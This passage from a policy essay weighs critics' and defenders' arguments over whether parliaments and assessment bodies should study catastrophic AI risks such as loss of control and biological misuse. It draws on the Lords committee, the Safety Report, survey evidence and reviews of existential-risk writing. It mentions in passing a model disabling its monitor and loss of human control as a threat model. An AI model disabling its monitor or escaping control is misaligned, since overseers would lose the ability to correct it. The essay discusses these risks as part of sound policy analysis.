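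The usual alternative is to wait until harm appears, and the consequences of waiting depend on the kind of harm. The Lords committee pointed out that the seat belt was invented in 1885 but British drivers did not have to wear one until 1983. Many people died in the meantime, but the law still protected those who drove after it passed. If people lost control of AI in the sense that Bengio and colleagues define, there might be no chance to pass a law afterwards. Loi and colleagues quote a second reason not to wait from William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two of the writers they criticise, who say that "some solutions need to be started well in advance". A safety institute, for example, needs years to hire staff and learn how to test models.

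The case for waiting is even weaker for biological weapons. The danger does not depend on AGI, machine consciousness or an intelligence explosion, and a single successful attack could kill thousands. Most of the critics' objections do not apply here because they concern superintelligence.

### Does attention to extreme risks crowd out the rest?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) tested part of the claim that talk of extreme risk takes attention from present harm, using survey experiments on more than 10,000 people. Participants who read about catastrophic AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which still concerned them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence about the public, but a parliament is different because its hours and staff are fixed,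 so time spent on one subject is taken from others.

The five documents give mixed evidence on whether attention to catastrophic risk displaces attention to present harms. The Lords committee covered both in one inquiry, writing about catastrophe as well as discrimination, data protection, child abuse images and market power, and giving copyright a whole chapter. It called existential risk exaggerated, and its chair, Baroness Stowell, warned against missing opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks", in a statement reported by Whittaker in *Large language models and generative AI*. But the 2026 edition of the Safety Report dropped subjects such as bias and privacy, which is the kind of displacement the critics describe. That loss is tolerable if another body covers those subjects, as GAO did for several of them, but a legislature that relied on the Safety Report alone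 would miss them.

The charge that this talk serves companies has less support. O'Shaughnessy's examples from 2023 are fair, since Altman's proposal would have placed little burden on OpenAI at the time. But SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024 that Bareis and colleagues cite as a product of alarm about existential risk, is evidence against the charge. It would have required safety tests and made large developers liable for catastrophic harm, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all argued against it before the governor vetoed it. Bareis and colleagues also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk into American policy, although he has publicly ridiculed the idea that AI will kill everyone.

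The Lords committee dealt with vested interests better than either side. It wrote that some organisations might gain by emphasising risk and others by downplaying it. The same report asked for protection against companies' influence inside the AI Safety Institute and for mandatory tests, because relying on voluntary promises from a few firms would be "naïve". Claims from interested parties should be checked, and mandatory tests are one way to do that. Pajot (2024), in a study for the French institute Ifri, expected competing stories about risk to keep shaping the negotiations over AI, which is another reason for a legislature to want its own evidence.

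### Each side's best reply

The critics' best reply is that a duty to consider every severe and uncertain harm has no limit. Offices would have to study whichever disaster had the most eloquent advocates. They need a test of plausibility, and Bareis and colleagues offer one as a list of questions for any claim about existential risk:

- Do the authors infer general ability from games and benchmarks?
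- Do they rely on consciousness or similar qualities?
- Do they define AGI, and say what would prove that it had arrived?
- Do they present the danger as something they can calculate?
- Do they take account of money, infrastructure and ownership?
- Who gains from the claim?

The list is useful for catching mistakes. Its question about benchmarks would have exposed OPECST's error over the MATH test. But it raises fewer objections to the 2026 Safety Report than to the 81 papers. Bengio and colleagues' account of loss of control does not depend on consciousness or AGI, and they decline to calculate a probability. They also take account of the social setting, since one of their three conditions is about where people deploy AI and what they allow it to do. They rely heavily on tests and on evidence from companies, and they acknowledge both weaknesses.

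Bareis and colleagues' search terms also limit what they can conclude. They looked for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so a paper that reported a model disabling its monitor but did not mention extinction would probably not have appeared. Their review shows that much of the academic writing about existential risk is poor, which is a valuable warning to an office about to rely on it. It cannot show that the danger is implausible, because the most relevant experiments were mostly outside the sample. Their list of questions is also only for people who raise the alarm. Boucher's claim that "most experts agree" on the limits of current AI cited nobody and should have faced the same questions.

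The best reply to the critics is that an assessment is the right way to correct the faults they describe. Nordmann complains that people leave out the conditions their claims depend on. An assessor's job is to state each condition and the evidence for it, as Bengio and colleagues did. Setting a risk aside is also a judgement about its plausibility, usually made in a sentence and without evidence. When an assessment body leaves the subject alone, legislators still hear about it from campaigners and companies, the sources the critics trust least.

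The two sides disagree less in practice than their language suggests. Loi and colleagues write that they take long-term risks seriously and reject AGI only as the sole focus, and they want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". O'Shaughnessy objected on cost grounds to policies that address only superintelligence. Neither argument counts against incident reporting, outside access to models or tests for biological misuse, since each of these would help with present harms or with dangers that do not depend on superintelligence. The arguments are stronger against a ban on developing superintelligence, because the ban's benefit depends almost entirely on the extreme risk being real.

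O'Shaughnessy allowed that evidence might one day show superintelligence to be more than science fiction, but wanted leaders to concentrate on other problems until then. This is reasonable only if somebody knows what the evidence would look like. O'Shaughnessy did not describe it, and neither had Boucher in 2020, so legislators had no way to tell when to stop setting the risk aside.
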